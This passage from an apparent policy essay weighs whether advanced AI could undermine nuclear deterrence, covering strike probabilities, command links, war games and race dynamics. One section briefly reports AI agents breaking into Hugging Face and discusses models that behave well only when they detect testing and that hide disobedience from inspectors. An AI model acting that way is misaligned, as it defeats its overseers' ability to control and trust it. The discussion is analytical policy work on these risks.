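To be 99 percent sure of destroying all 50 launchers, the attacker could miss no more than about one in 5,000 on average. The attacker would also have to destroy the submarines, silos and bombers at the same time.

The third column assumes that what happens to one launcher has no bearing on the others. An attack on the command links they share would break that assumption, because one success could silence all the survivors. Let c be the chance that such an attack works. The chance of no retaliation is then

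c + (1 − c)p⁵⁰

In the last column, c is one half. An attacker who misses a few launchers can still escape retaliation if nobody can order those launchers to fire, so an official should give AI's ability to attack networks at least as much attention as its ability to find trucks.

Governments have prepared for the loss of their command systems. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. These arrangements make c smaller, though they also make an accidental launch more likely.

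Shared failures can hurt the attacker too. If a new decoy fools the software that identifies launchers once, it may fool the software all 50 times. The attacker could then have a 95 percent chance of destroying every launcher and a 5 percent chance of destroying none, with the chance of destroying any given launcher still 95 percent. Only a war would test the whole attack, so the attacker could not be sure which calculation applied.

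Officials also disagree about how much retaliation a country could accept. Many academics think a strike that destroys 90 percent of an enemy's weapons is nearly worthless, because the other 10 percent would devastate the attacker. American policy has long given more weight to limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. An official who takes the American view needs much less evidence to conclude that AI has changed the nuclear balance.

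Even a president who could disarm an enemy might not try. The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not think the public would tolerate it. Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles with smaller warheads could weaken this restraint by reducing the death toll from tens of millions to tens of thousands. Fearon thinks a planned attack is unlikely and, like Rendall and colleagues, worries more about mutual fear in a crisis.

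A government could learn a good deal by hunting its own forces. If AI tracked every American submarine for months while the crews did all they could to hide, officials would have strong reason to doubt that submarines were safe. If cheap decoys kept defeating each new model, officials would have reason to trust the submarines. The test would reveal less about foreign submarines, which make different sounds and sail in different waters, and it would not show that anyone could sink a whole fleet within minutes.

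### Whether the owner keeps control

An advanced AI gives its owner no advantage if it stops obeying, as Katzke and Futerman warned. Supporters of a race can reply that developers already correct many kinds of bad behavior and will have better tools by the time such an AI exists. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 are evidence that present controls can fail, although those agents were far from able to defeat an army. An official who trusts the controls should reconsider if such incidents become more serious as models improve, or if models behave well only when they can tell they are being tested. An official who distrusts the controls should be reassured if outside experts, free to set traps and inspect a model's internal workings, repeatedly fail to find hidden disobedience in more capable models. Such results would be less reassuring for a model weaker than its supervisors,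 since they might not carry over to one that can outwit them.

### Who could produce the evidence

The most persuasive evidence would probably come from independent reviewers with access to secret information, as it did from the JASON scientists on nuclear tests. A panel on whether AI could be militarily decisive would need secret information about both what unreleased models can do and how submarines, launchers and command networks operate, and few people have both. Winter-Levy says AI experts are not experts on nuclear deterrence, and nuclear experts do not always follow the latest advances in AI. Lalwani recommends reviewing nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, which would be a natural first task for the panel.

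A secret review might convince only the government that ordered it. If American reviewers found that AI could not locate Chinese launchers, Beijing would have little reason to believe them. If they found a weakness in American submarines, Washington would hide the finding while engineers fixed the problem. Officials could also bias the answer through their choice of reviewers or by asking only about that year's models. The 1969 review of biological weapons had the advantage that several agencies with different interests took part.

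War games can show how people who hold a belief would act on it. RAND has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). RAND says players act as the president's senior national security advisers, recommending a response to an AI crisis. Rich Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, each using one of nine scenarios. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders played for more than 1,400 hours in total, which works out at about 13 people a session.

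*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures.

This result supports the view that perceived value drives policy, since players in the same exercise reached different conclusions because their beliefs differed. It is weak evidence about real governments, because the players were making recommendations in a two-hour game. It also doesn't show whether the believers were right. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in another of the exercises gave priority to faster analysis of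 AI and cyber threats, sturdier infrastructure and a response plan written in advance. Those priorities are useful advice but would hardly change anyone's estimate of AI's military value.

Designers of other games decide in advance how the world will respond. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. Players may learn from this that export controls have drawbacks, but not how serious they are, because the rules and the moderator determine the outcome.

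Surveys of officials would measure belief more directly. The 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite asked AI experts when machines would outperform people, not whether the winner could disarm a nuclear power. A useful survey would ask officials about each of the four conditions separately and which findings would change their minds. Researchers could repeat it after a briefing by experts who disagree with one another. Anonymous answers would help, since an official whose budget depends on the race has a reason to exaggerate in public. But Chinese leaders are unlikely to take part.

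### What the evidence might lead governments to do

A finding that today's models cannot track submarines might not weaken the belief that AI will be militarily decisive, because believers are mostly thinking of later models. Similarly, Captain Crozier's hopes for aircraft in 1899 did not depend on the balloons of his day. Fearon compares such arguments to Calvinball, the *Calvin and Hobbes* game in which players make up the rules as they go. If people may assume that future AI will have any ability physics allows, no defense will ever seem good enough.

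Fearon therefore looks for limits that would hold for any AI. If a general chooses a route by tossing a coin in a private room, no computer can predict the choice. An AI also cannot reliably forecast a unique event, such as a disarming strike, when it has no real cases to learn from. The RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that combining the sensor data needed to find every weapon may be beyond any computer, although Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Findings about such limits should stay valid longer than test scores, but they cover only the methods of attack that people have thought of.

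Strong evidence that AI would be decisive could make the leading country refuse a limit more firmly. Pimpale expects a leader to guard its advantage, as Nixon did with MIRVs. Such evidence could also give the weaker country more reason to attack first, a danger that Patell and Guest model. Let V be what the weaker country loses if the leader uses its advantage to threaten its survival, and c the cost of a war to prevent this. Let p be the chance that a leader who now intends to show restraint becomes aggressive later, perhaps after an election. The weaker country holds back only if

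pV ≤ c

A government that thinks domination would be five times as bad as war can tolerate a 20 percent chance that the country leading in AI turns aggressive. That falls to 5 percent if new evidence convinces the government that domination would be 20 times as bad. Patell and Guest add that real governments would doubt whether a decisive advantage was possible and whether the leading country was close to one. These doubts make war less likely, so proof that removed them would make it more likely.

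The belief can do harm even if it is false. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see a race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as a serious danger to the United States. They propose making the AI industry more resilient as one way to deter conflict over it. Evidence that nuclear forces remain safe could also help. Horowitz (2026) judges that nuclear powers confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation.

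The same proof of decisive power could strengthen the case for a mutual limit if neither government was confident of getting it first, or if it also showed that the winner might lose control of its AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes the race with a series of game models and, like Katzke and Futerman, finds that shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

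The effect of the proof would depend largely on when it arrived. A warning based on physical limits or partial tests could reach both governments while each still thought it might lose. A working system would be far more convincing, but its owner would already have the advantage that a limit was supposed to prevent.
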